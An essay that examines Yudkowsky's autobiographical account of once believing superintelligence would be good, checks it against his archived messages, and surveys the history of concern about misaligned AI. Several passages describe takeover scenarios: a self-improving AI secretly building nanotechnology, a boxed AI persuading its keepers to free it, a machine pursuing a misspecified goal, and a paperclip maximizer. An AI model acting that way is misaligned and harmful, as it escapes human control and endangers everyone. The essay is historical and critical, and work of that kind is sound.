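In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky asks how a practised rationalist could have missed something so obvious for "six damned years". Most of his answer is in the first five essays, where he describes a quarrel with his parents, the books he read as a child, a decision not to define his terms, and a talent for winning arguments. Some of these explain why he came to believe that a superintelligence would be good, and others why he kept believing it.

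### Parents, science fiction and technology

When Yudkowsky questioned the Jewish religion as a child, his parents told him that logic has limits and that he would see the truth of Judaism when he had more experience. They gave much the same answer when he objected to other things they did. A child cannot win this argument by reasoning better, because it rests on his lack of experience. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls deciding that people who played down intelligence did not understand it.

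Yudkowsky now thinks he drew the wrong lesson. His score on the SAT, a college entrance test, was high for an eleven-year-old, but his parents would have scored higher as adults and could have beaten him in any fair contest. He thinks they used their intelligence to defend a mistake. That should have worried him, since he was about to rely on the moral reasoning of a very intelligent machine, but he concluded only that experience was overrated.

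His admiration then became self-reinforcing. He thought intelligence had shaped everything about his own life and was the most unfairly distributed of all advantages, so he wanted to give everyone more of it, himself included. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion and came to believe that intelligence would transform the future. Each benefit he credited to intelligence made the next easier to believe. He suggests that this spiral began to produce false beliefs around the time he became sure that a superintelligence could travel faster than light. By the time someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he was used to crediting intelligence with whatever was good.

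Yudkowsky learned his faith in technology at home and from science fiction. His father used to say that if today's rules had existed a hundred years ago, the government would have banned cars to protect saddle makers. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, a reply to people who predicted that the world would soon run out of resources. He came to divide people into scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards, and their opponents, who had resisted smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. He thought anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits was either showing off or looking for an excuse to regulate it.

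In *Raised in Technophilia* he still defends part of this attitude. He cites an estimate that slow approval of new drugs in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs and causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying useful ones. On those figures, caution does 4 to 24 times as much harm as good. But a society can survive both kinds of mistake and learn from them. No history could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it, so a good record so far is weak evidence about that danger.

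Pournelle often warned that an astronaut who is careless even once about sealing a pressure suit will die. The young Yudkowsky paid little attention, because such deaths happened to minor characters and the hero usually survived. He thought cars so dangerous that he was reluctant to learn to drive, yet he acted as if nothing could end the future of intelligent life.

These influences make the belief easier to understand, but many people had similar ones. Bostrom and Billy Brown belonged to the same mailing list and also hoped for superintelligence, but neither thought that intelligence would make a machine good, so enthusiasm for technology cannot be the whole explanation. The quarrel with his parents is more particular to Yudkowsky and bears directly on his belief, because the objection that intelligence has nothing to do with goodness sounded like something they would say. But he cannot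 know from his own life alone whether he would have believed the same thing with different parents.

### The refusal to define intelligence

Yudkowsky left "intelligence" undefined because he had seen AI researchers define it as something modest, such as logical reasoning, then build a simple program that proved theorems and announce that they had created intelligence. He had also seen projects fail because their designers insisted on elegant mathematics that worked only for toy problems. He decided that no neat equation could describe real intelligence. In 2000 he made an exception for Bayes's theorem, and in *My Best and Worst Mistake* he says that needing an exception should perhaps have made him suspect the whole rule.

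He calls the refusal one of his worst mistakes because it let him reason loosely, though he doesn't show exactly where. One place is the step from intelligence to morality. He used "intelligence" to mean the power to take stars apart when he thought about the future, and something closer to self-knowledge when he thought about ethics. He argued that wisdom needs self-awareness and that self-awareness needs intelligence. This shows at most that a wise person must be intelligent, not that a machine able to take stars apart would be wise. Because he used one word for both meanings, he could easily miss the difference.

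Yudkowsky thinks his mistake was to draw firm conclusions about something he barely understood. He does not think he should have written down a definition at once, because nobody can define a thing correctly before understanding it. People who know nothing about atoms and molecules do better to call fire "that orangey-bright thing" and investigate it.

Defining intelligence was only one possible remedy. Bostrom pointed out in 1998, without a precise account of intelligence, that some very intelligent people are very wicked. Yudkowsky could have taken this objection seriously with the vague idea he already had.

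The refusal was also one of his best mistakes. Because he expected no simple answer, he did not stop at his first clever idea, and he read widely about the brain, the mind and evolution. He draws the moral that what people end up doing "screens off" their reasons for doing it, a phrase from probability theory. If a student has read the books, what she knows doesn't depend on whether she read them for a good reason or a bad one.

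This is a sensible way to judge the results, and Yudkowsky admits that he was lucky. He did several right things for wrong reasons, and he notes that if he had hit a real dead end, readers would probably never have heard from him. Other people may have refused to define intelligence, learned nothing from it, and never written popular essays about it.

### Why the belief lasted

Yudkowsky's skill in argument did more to preserve his belief than to produce it. *The final book of rationality*, a blog summary of the last part of his ebook, repeats the example from *A Prodigy of Refutation*. In 1996, someone on a transhumanist mailing list said that nobody should develop an AI without a control system to watch it and make sure it could do nothing bad. Yudkowsky was good at finding flaws in such proposals, and he took winning these arguments as a sign that his own view was correct.

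His refutations of other people's plans were weak evidence for his own, although in a debate the person whose plan hasn't been refuted looks like the winner. Suppose that three plans for a superintelligence each have a 10 per cent chance of being the one that works, and that there is a 70 per cent chance that none of them does. If someone refutes two of the plans completely, the chance that the third works rises only to 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 per cent. Most of the probability that the two plans lost goes to the possibility that none of the three works.

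A reader in the Less Wrong discussion thread *Seq Rerun A Prodigy of Refutation* quotes a passage from the essay. In it, Yudkowsky warns that people can ruin themselves while thinking, correctly, "Clearly I'm winning this argument," and says that nobody can rely on others to find their mistakes. Another reader replies that he relies heavily on others for this and that it works well if one invites their arguments and listens. This reader has a point, because by 1998 Bostrom and Dan Fabulich had both pointed out the main mistake by telling Yudkowsky that a mind could be very intelligent without acting morally.

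Opposing arguments did not persuade Yudkowsky because he held them to a stricter standard. He asked whether the evidence allowed him to believe ideas he liked, but whether it forced him to believe ideas he disliked. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he connects this with motivated skepticism, the psychologists' term for examining unwelcome claims more strictly than welcome ones. He had not heard of it at the time, and he thought of science as a contest in which people took sides and the best argument won, so he felt no duty to argue against himself.

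Other habits made it harder for him to change his mind later. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky suggests that people have an instinct to keep their old plans, and another to defend what they have argued for in public, because being wrong is humiliating. His love of technology was also an obstacle, because admitting that technology might need restraint felt like joining the self-important moderates he despised, who smiled at both sides and called them immature.

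Yudkowsky observes that seeing other people's stupidity pushed him too far in the opposite direction, and much of his account fits this pattern. He overvalued intelligence because his parents dismissed it, used no definitions because AI researchers used bad ones, and distrusted every warning because opponents of technology were often wrong.

He nevertheless denies that any of this was his "ultimate flaw". He thinks his fondness for intelligence and love of technology could not have misled him if he had never taken a position without rigour. This is true, but it would be true of almost any mistake, because someone who never accepts a claim without adequate grounds will seldom accept a false one. The influence of his parents and Pournelle is still needed to explain why he made this mistake and not another.

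### What his messages confirm

Yudkowsky wrote the essays from memory and told readers that he did not trust his reconstruction. He could have checked much of it, because an archive of the Extropians list existed by November 2002.

The archive supports his account of how highly he valued intelligence in 1996. On 28 November of that year, he wrote to someone *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology, saying that intelligence enhancement was "far more powerful" and that human history would end in less than thirty years (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*). In the 2008 essay, he likewise remembers deciding that nanotechnology would only be a tool that intelligence produces.

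The message also shows how freely he reasoned about intelligence. He assumed that computers double in power every 18 months because researchers improve them. Once computers can do the research, each doubling should take half as long as the one before, so the time needed for all future doublings is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years. Three years after that, he wrote, computing power "goes to infinity", which would put the Singularity around 2025.

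He told his correspondent that these arguments were "actually totally implausible". Bacteria in a dish also double regularly, yet they do not outweigh the world after four days. But bacteria can't think, so he believed the forecast might also be too pessimistic. His objection does not address the calculation's assumption that a computer equals a human researcher once it is as fast as a brain. A fast computer without the right program can do no research at all. An author who had tried to say what intelligence is would have been more likely to notice this.

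The records also support his account of how he came to fear nanotechnology. He recalls that between 1997 and 1998 he kept his plan to build AI first but changed the reason for it. In the 1996 message, nanotechnology promises a materialist utopia, and intelligence will overtake it. By January 1999, when Yudkowsky argued with Brown about nanotechnological weapons, nanotechnology had become his reason to build AI quickly. The two messages can't show, however, when he first saw the danger or that an argument about defences led him to see it.

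The 1999 message is also good evidence of his double standard. He was certain that no shield could stop nanotechnology designed as a weapon, yet he thought that keeping an AI sane mostly meant avoiding stupid mistakes. In 2008 he recalls arguing that people could not expect to defend against programmable matter when they could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. He did not apply this argument to AI, although an AI is also a program.

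*The Plan to Singularity* also confirms that Yudkowsky was willing to act on a best guess. In it, he guarantees "no perfection" and claims no authority, but says he intends to spend his life making the plan real. In 2008 he says that he had treated the phrase "best guess" as an excuse, and this looks like an example.

### Where the accounts differ

When Yudkowsky noticed the danger from nanotechnology, he told himself that he must have flinched from the thought of human extinction. His messages from 1996 and 1998 do not read as if he had flinched, since in both he was prepared, at least in principle, to let superintelligences kill everyone.

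The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the essay concerns the survival of all intelligent life from Earth, not just humanity. In 1996 Yudkowsky could imagine humanity ending while assuming that superintelligences would carry on, so he may well have failed to question whether intelligent life would survive. But optimism about the future of intelligence differs from optimism about people. A reader who expected a hopeful young man, knowing only his chapter on technophilia, might be surprised by the messages of 1998.

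The essays also make him seem less self-critical than he was. He had told the Extropians list that his early picture of the future suited his wishes suspiciously well, and he had publicly corrected a mistake about AI design. But he did not apply the same scrutiny to his assumption that a mind which understood morality would obey it, so his main criticism of himself is still valid, though too general.

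The largest difference concerns why Yudkowsky changed his mind. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he stresses what he owed to Brian Atkins, whereas *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gives a technical reason. Both accounts may be true. He could have started on the problem for a personal reason and found a technical one along the way, and he would have had little cause to discuss his donor in a design document. But he wrote the 2001 account within about a year of the events, so it deserves more weight on what changed his design.

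Some of Yudkowsky's account can't be checked. There are no messages from his conversations with his parents, and he never showed readers the unfinished science-fiction story that he credits with his final insight.

### When he changed his mind

Yudkowsky describes several changes, and the evidence for each is different.

| Change | In the 2008 essays | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts that programmers may have to supply an AI's goals | 2000 | His messages of September 2000 agree |
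| He gives up the open-source plan | By 2001 | A note on *The Plan to Singularity* says much of it has been obsolete since July 2000 |
| He makes Friendliness an AI's main goal | Still a contingency plan in 2001 | It is the main goal in a message of September 2000 |
| He sees that a superintelligence could pursue any goal | 2002 or later | A commenter remembers "about a year earlier" |
| He decides that he is not ready to build an AI | Late 2002 | The Less Wrong wiki entry gives 2003 |

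The commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". The institute launched version 1.0 in June 2001, so either this memory is also off by a few months or the commenter had read a draft.

The text partly supports the commenter. The AI that turns the universe into copies of its programmer has a goal as absurd as making paperclips, and Yudkowsky was already designing safeguards against it. Perhaps he thought the risk was worth guarding against before he became certain it was real. He clearly had no doubt by May 2003, when he answered Bill Hibbard.

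The one-year difference matters because his explanation depends on the order of events. In the essay, the insight comes after "Levels of Organization", which he wrote in 2002. If he had already understood the point in 2001, the chapter can't have come before the insight. His phrase "six damned years" doesn't settle the question, because six years from his 1996 promise of ethical superintelligences is 2002, while six years from the 1997 design is 2003.

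His decision to stop building is also hard to date. His message of 9 December 2002 about enhancing human intelligence is compatible with a recent change of mind, but he didn't announce one. The change may have taken months, in which case a single date in an essay makes it look more sudden than it was.

### How people remember their old opinions

Psychologists have studied this kind of memory by recording people's opinions and later asking what those opinions were. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on several issues, including whether schools should bus pupils to other districts to achieve racial integration. Some days later, they put students who agreed about busing into discussion groups with a well-prepared student who argued the other side. Many changed their minds. The researchers then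 asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. The students recalled answers much closer to their new opinions than their actual answers had been, while a comparison group without the discussion recalled theirs accurately.

Later researchers found the same bias by other methods. In two experiments reported in *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change*, Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams (2018) had people read a one-sided text about whether spanking is effective discipline for children. Readers who changed their minds tended to remember their earlier belief as closer to the new one than it had been. Gregory Markus (1986), in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes*, used a survey that asked American parents and their grown-up children for their political views in 1973 and then, in 1982, asked them to recall those views. Most of the recalled answers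 matched their 1982 opinions better than their 1973 ones. Both studies make it unlikely that the result of the 1973 experiment was due to chance, though neither repeats it exactly. The nine years between the survey's interviews are also close to the gap between Yudkowsky's early messages and his essays.

This bias makes people underestimate how much they have changed. Yudkowsky might seem to have the opposite problem, since he stresses how wrong he used to be. Anne Wilson and Michael Ross's *From Chump to Champ* (2001) reports six studies of how people judge their earlier selves. They found that people tend to rate their more distant past selves less favourably than their present selves. In one study, students thought they had improved during a term, although the ratings they had given at the time showed no improvement. People were also harsher about themselves at the same point in the past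 when the wording of the question made it feel further away. Wilson and Ross argue that criticising an earlier self is a way to feel better about the present one.

Ross had found something similar with Michael Conway in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). Students who took a study skills course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had said at the time, while students on a waiting list did not. The course did not improve grades, but students who expected it to help could believe that it had by remembering their original skills as worse than they were. Ross took part in both projects, so the evidence for this effect comes from a narrower group of researchers than the evidence that people remember their old opinions as too close to their new ones.

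People may therefore err in either direction, and both errors seem possible in Yudkowsky's essays. In his reconstruction, his 1997 self says that we see no reason why wiping out humanity should be right, which sounds gentler than his 1998 messages and closer to what he thought in 2008. But he also forgets or leaves out the times he doubted himself, and he treats Friendliness as an afterthought in 2001, when it was already central to his design. Labels like "Eliezer1997" may have encouraged this by making his past self feel like a stranger.

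This doesn't prove that memory misled him on any particular point. The experimental results are averages, mostly for people recalling a questionnaire answer that they had little reason to think about again. Yudkowsky had defended his belief in public for years and planned his life around it, so he was unlikely to forget that he had held it. He also avoids calling his younger self, Eliezer1998, a complete idiot. He writes that this would be "a comfortable out", because he had been a sharp and careful thinker by ordinary standards and had failed anyway.

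Yudkowsky says he wrote the essays to teach. He wanted to leave a trail so that other people would need less luck than he had, and he describes his blog posts as the letter he wished he could have sent to himself. A writer with this aim will naturally choose events that illustrate a lesson and describe them in its terms. Yudkowsky explains his youth with concepts he did not yet have, such as the affective death spiral and motivated skepticism. The explanation could still be true, but the neat fit between his life and his advice is poor evidence for the advice, because he selected the events and the lessons together.

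Yudkowsky's willingness to embarrass himself is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be in most memoirs. We normally trust an admission because it makes the speaker look bad. But by 2008 he was teaching people how to notice their mistakes, and having noticed and corrected a large one of his own helped qualify him to do so. His admissions are therefore most convincing where the archive contains the mistake itself, as it does for his 1999 remark about how easy it would be to keep an AI sane.

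## What the change of mind shows about where concern about misaligned AI came from

Yudkowsky's change of mind seems to show that concern about misaligned AI began among people who wanted superintelligence, not among opponents of technology. It might also suggest that few people would be worried today if he had kept his 1997 belief. Anyone who hears his present warnings has to decide whether to trust him more because he admitted how wrong he was at twenty, or less because he had been so sure.

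### An enthusiast's plan

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. The essay treated people who feared AI as an obstacle. Yudkowsky expected much of the public to oppose the project, some of them because they had "learned their reflex reactions from watching Star Trek". He wanted his supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. He also wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries, in case they had to move to Australia or China, and to be able to continue anonymously if a government banned the project. He predicted that opponents would accuse them of plotting to end humanity whether or not they admitted it. His later judgment of his 1997 design implies that the opponents might have been right that the project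 would end humanity, though wrong that its supporters were plotting to do so.

The last stage of the plan closely resembles his later warnings. The researchers would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days and run their best program on it. The AI would redesign itself until it was far more intelligent than any human. With a microscope that can move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine in the institute's basement, it would develop nanotechnology in a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread secretly around the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. In 2000, Yudkowsky expected these machines to end the 150,000 deaths that occur every day. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he describes a hostile AI that uses nearly the same method, ordering proteins by email to make its first nanomachines, but by then he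 expected the machines to kill everybody.

Enthusiasts like Yudkowsky had already worked out how a superintelligence might take over the world, so they only had to reconsider what goals it would have. People who thought superintelligence was impossible had no reason to consider its goals at all.

But enthusiasm also kept Yudkowsky from asking which kind of Singularity to aim for. He wrote that people could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". At the rate of progress at the time, he expected nanotechnology in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He thought investment might bring AI forward by ten years, but did not think it could bring uploading forward by thirty. He considered whether minds that began as human might be nicer than minds that began as AIs. Even so, he argued, supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI projects, because the fight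 would make both technologies less likely to arrive in time and a nanotechnological war more likely.

He in effect compared actions by their expected utility. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity, while for another the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. He gave no values, but if a Singularity is worth 100, a war −100 and anything else 0, the first action is worth 50 − 30 = 20 and the second 45 − 20 = 25. A slower and more careful course, with a 25 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance of a Singularity, comes last at −5.

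Now suppose that half of the Singularities that the first two actions produce are as bad as a war, but only a tenth of those that the careful course produces are that bad. The three actions are then worth −30, −20 and −9, so the careful course is best. Yudkowsky could not have reached this result in 2000, because he listed the Singularity as a single outcome with a single value.

### What the Singularity Institute was for

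Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. Its stated purpose changed over the years. Timelines Wiki gives the wording on the institute's early tax forms. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reproduces the Singularity Institute's own announcement from spring 2001, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the Singularity Institute has a later mission statement.

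| When | Stated purpose | Who would build the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006, tax forms | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The institute |
| 2001, announcement | To study self-improving AI and Friendly AI, to persuade other projects to adopt Friendly AI, and in the long term to "directly implement" the Singularity | The institute, unless another project got there first |
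| After it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 | To develop "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems", so that such systems are safer | Anyone |

The institute took up Friendliness almost at once. The word on its tax form may not date from the founding in July 2000, because organizations file after the year ends, but Yudkowsky was using it in messages by September. The institute was much slower to drop the word "create", which stayed on the forms for about four years after Yudkowsky, by his own account, had decided he was not ready to build an AI.

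Other documents support this. Timelines Wiki reports that Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed bright programmers. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) discusses a recruitment page, online by 2005, where Yudkowsky wrote that a better theory of AI might let a project succeed with very few people, provided they were brilliant. So when he said he had stopped, he meant that he would not write an AI he did not understand. He still expected his small team to write an AI eventually.

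The institute changed course again as other organizations began to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky, its founder, had once made plans to evade the regulation of AI, but in 2023 he drew wide attention with a public campaign to halt the development of advanced AI. In 2024 the institute set up a team to work on technical questions about how governments could regulate it.

### Earlier warnings

Others had warned about intelligent machines before Yudkowsky changed his mind, but they did not all fear the same thing. Fearing a powerful machine is different from fearing that its makers will give it the wrong goal.

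Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, feared that a machine would be given the wrong goal. He described the danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, nineteen years before Yudkowsky was born. In it, he imagines a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for victory do not match what the country really wants, the machine may win under those rules by sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener warned that when a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we must be sure that its purpose is the one we desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

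Wiener's machine is too fast for anyone to stop, though it does not have to be more intelligent than people and does not resist correction. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have instructed it to do. But the machine in Wiener's example can destroy a country without a will of its own, by following instructions that leave something out.

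I. J. Good, a British statistician, introduced the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He feared losing control of the machine but did not explain what would make it disobedient. He was also an enthusiast, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Good thus changed his mind in much the same way as Yudkowsky, apparently without his help, and in the year when Yudkowsky was defending the Singularity against Bostrom.

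Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He did not think people could keep such a mind locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have almost two years to think for each minute of theirs, and could come up with advice that would set it free. He also doubted that built-in rules would help. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Vinge worried about power and competition, and his argument would hold even if programmers could write down exactly the goals they wanted.

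Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000, three months before Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded their institute. He feared that small groups would use self-replicating products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for mass destruction, and that intelligent robots would eventually displace people. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Of these writers, Joy comes closest to opposing technology, and he mainly feared misuse and replacement. He began to worry seriously after a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known enthusiasts for intelligent machines.

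In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom illustrated the danger with the now familiar example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He cites *Creating Friendly AI* and uses Yudkowsky's word "friendliness" for the goal an AI should have. But Bostrom had tried to tell Yudkowsky in 1998 that intelligence does not make a mind good, so he did not get that idea from Yudkowsky.

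The idea did not depend on Yudkowsky's change of mind, since Wiener had most of it in 1960 and Bostrom had it while Yudkowsky still rejected it. It also came not only from converted enthusiasts but from Wiener, who had spent years warning about what automation would do to society.

### What Yudkowsky added

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought concern about misaligned AI to a wide audience, and Yudkowsky's influence on the book is well documented. Bostrom discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length as a way to choose an AI's goals. He also borrows Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, which places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, far above a mouse. Bostrom influenced Yudkowsky too, as an editor of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains two of Yudkowsky's chapters.

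Garfinkel describes the arguments in *Superintelligence* as "somewhat fleshed out and tweaked versions" of Yudkowsky's. This probably gives Bostrom too little credit, because he claimed there was a danger at least as early as Yudkowsky did. His clearest borrowing is from Yudkowsky's work on what to do about the danger, which Yudkowsky began only after changing his mind.

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo disagreed about how important Yudkowsky had been. Shah was not sure that many fewer people would be working on the problem without him. *Superintelligence* might well have appeared anyway, Shah thought, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell would probably still be giving talks about it. He had also heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Ngo thought that hindsight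 makes the arguments look easier to invent than they were, and that most people in Yudkowsky's position would have said many more foolish things. But they agreed that Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by getting people to start technical work earlier.

Russell's history gives some support to Shah. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, whose first edition, in 1995, already asked what would happen if the field succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that researchers had defined success badly. They give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective, so if the objective is wrong, a better machine does more damage. He traces the point to Wiener's 1960 article. Russell had no theory that a superintelligence would be good by nature. He came to the problem by asking what was wrong with the methods he taught.

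Russell also arrived at a similar remedy. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let themselves be switched off. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its description of Friendliness as a theory that might be false. Because the two men started from such different places, the idea is less likely to be a product of either one's biography. Their routes were not completely separate, though, since the third edition of Russell's textbook, published in 2009, discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI.

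### Do the early errors count against him?

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He took misaligned AI seriously, and put the risk that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. But he thought Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

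Garfinkel considers two of his examples fairly clear. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began developing a programming language for the purpose, called Flare and described as "really good", but cancelled it in 2003.

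Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky thought it most likely that a small team would create a superintelligence "in a basement", using a few deep insights and little computing power. Hanson asked whether he expected economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that this sounded wrong except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel acknowledges the correction but still finds the forecast extreme. He points out that progress in AI has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

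The nanotechnology forecast is the most telling because it resembles the later one about AI. In both, a new technology will soon arrive and kill everyone by default, and most people have not noticed. When Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI, he stopped believing that a superintelligence would be good, but he kept his beliefs about how soon it might come and how quickly it would take over. He also remained confident, having been 98 per cent sure in 1998 that the Singularity was a good thing, provided that anything is.

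Yudkowsky has described his mistakes in public and at length, which few forecasters do, and a defender could cite this in his favor. Garfinkel had considered this defense, but he read the autobiographical writing as an explanation of why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI, and found no acknowledgement of the failed forecasts in it. The essays largely support his reading. *Raised in Technophilia* presents the young Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology as the first sign that he was becoming more sensible, and doesn't suggest that he was badly wrong about when the technology would arrive.

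The essays are therefore a good reason to listen to Yudkowsky on whether intelligence makes a mind moral, since he closely examined his own mistake about it. They lend much less support to any particular probability of extinction, which also depends on kinds of forecasts he did not examine.

Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but strongly disagreed with Garfinkel's conclusion. He argued that people who make no bold claims have no bad predictions for critics to collect, and that anyone who does make them in a new field will have a mixed record. He thought we should ask which thinkers have identified the right problems, then correct for their overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually good at having ideas and still be a poor source of probabilities, and that once people already take a risk seriously, the probabilities are what they need.

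Shah showed why the number matters with the example of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, which achieves nothing if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. With a 99.99 per cent chance of doom from AI, such work matters in only one possible future in 10,000. With a 50 per cent chance, it matters in one of two, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95 per cent. Compared with that estimate, a 50 per cent chance makes the work 10 times as valuable, which is still enough to change how a charity spends its money.

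Ngo replied that nobody should adopt the extreme figure in the first place. Suppose that Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. Someone who halves his figure for overconfidence and gives him 30 per cent of the weight arrives at

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice what they would have believed without him, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely decides anything in such an uncertain field. Shah objected that the method hides large differences, because two people who nearly agree on whether a plan is sound may still disagree enormously about how much good it would do if it were.

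Another commenter worried that people in a community will stop trying out ambitious ideas if they expect others to hold one confident mistake against them forever. This is a reason to judge Yudkowsky's arguments on their merits, as Garfinkel also recommended, but it does not make Yudkowsky's probabilities more reliable. Garfinkel had said in his post that he deliberately picked poor predictions, and he later conceded that he had done too little to weigh them against Yudkowsky's contributions. He still thought they showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

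### Is "not automatically nice" a reason for alarm?

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan raised a more basic objection on the blog EconLog. Yudkowsky had asked him which of four claims he denied. In simplified form, they were:

1. An AI can have almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI with almost any goal has reasons to take resources from people and to hide its intentions.
3. An AI may gain ability very quickly, or become far more capable than people.
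4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted the second claim, but he found the third implausible. He also denied that the fourth follows, because "not automatically nice" is "a flimsy reason to worry". Human beings are not automatically nice either. He said Yudkowsky's conclusion requires showing that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He thought this plausible, but only because governments would make some un-nice AIs on purpose, and that frightened him no more than un-nice governments already did.

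Caplan is right that the first claim proves little, because it restates the orthogonality thesis, under which a bad superintelligence is possible but not necessarily likely.

But Caplan also accepted the second claim, and a commenter called John pointed out that this makes dangerous AIs easy to create by accident. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could harm us without anyone intending it, if it has a reason to use our atoms. Caplan's main defence is his rejection of the third claim. People who are not nice rarely destroy everyone else, because others are about as powerful as they are. Another commenter, Swami, added that people are nice largely because they depend on one another, and that a superintelligence might not depend on us at all.

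In his own comment, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter and asked whether Caplan doubted the danger because he thought a paperclip maximizer would be harmless even if it was smarter than us, was unlikely ever to become smarter, or was unlikely to exist unless a government built one. He declined to name a year for advanced AI, but said that he seemed to be planning for something 8 to 40 years away, or between 2024 and 2056. He also made a testable prediction, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if life went on as before for another two years after an AI could pass for human in a one-hour test of every ability that conversation can reveal.

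One sceptical commenter gave each of the four claims even odds, multiplied them to get about 6 per cent, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about. The multiplication assumes the claims are independent, but the fourth is supposed to follow from the others. The conclusion is also odd, because a 6 per cent chance of destroying the world is higher than most people would accept for anything, and slightly above the range that Garfinkel, himself a critic of Yudkowsky, called "extremely high".

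### How people tell the story now

The science writer Adam Becker begins *More Everything Forever* (2025), his attack on Silicon Valley's hopes for the future, with Yudkowsky's ideas. Farrell (2025), reviewing the book, summarizes them as perfect health, immortality and a "glorious transhumanist future" if we get AI right, and extinction if we get it wrong. On this account, Yudkowsky had the same picture of what AI can do when he was an enthusiast as when he became a prophet of doom. Becker has good evidence for this continuity, including the basement laboratory of 2000, though Yudkowsky emphasizes the break in his thinking in his 2008 essays.

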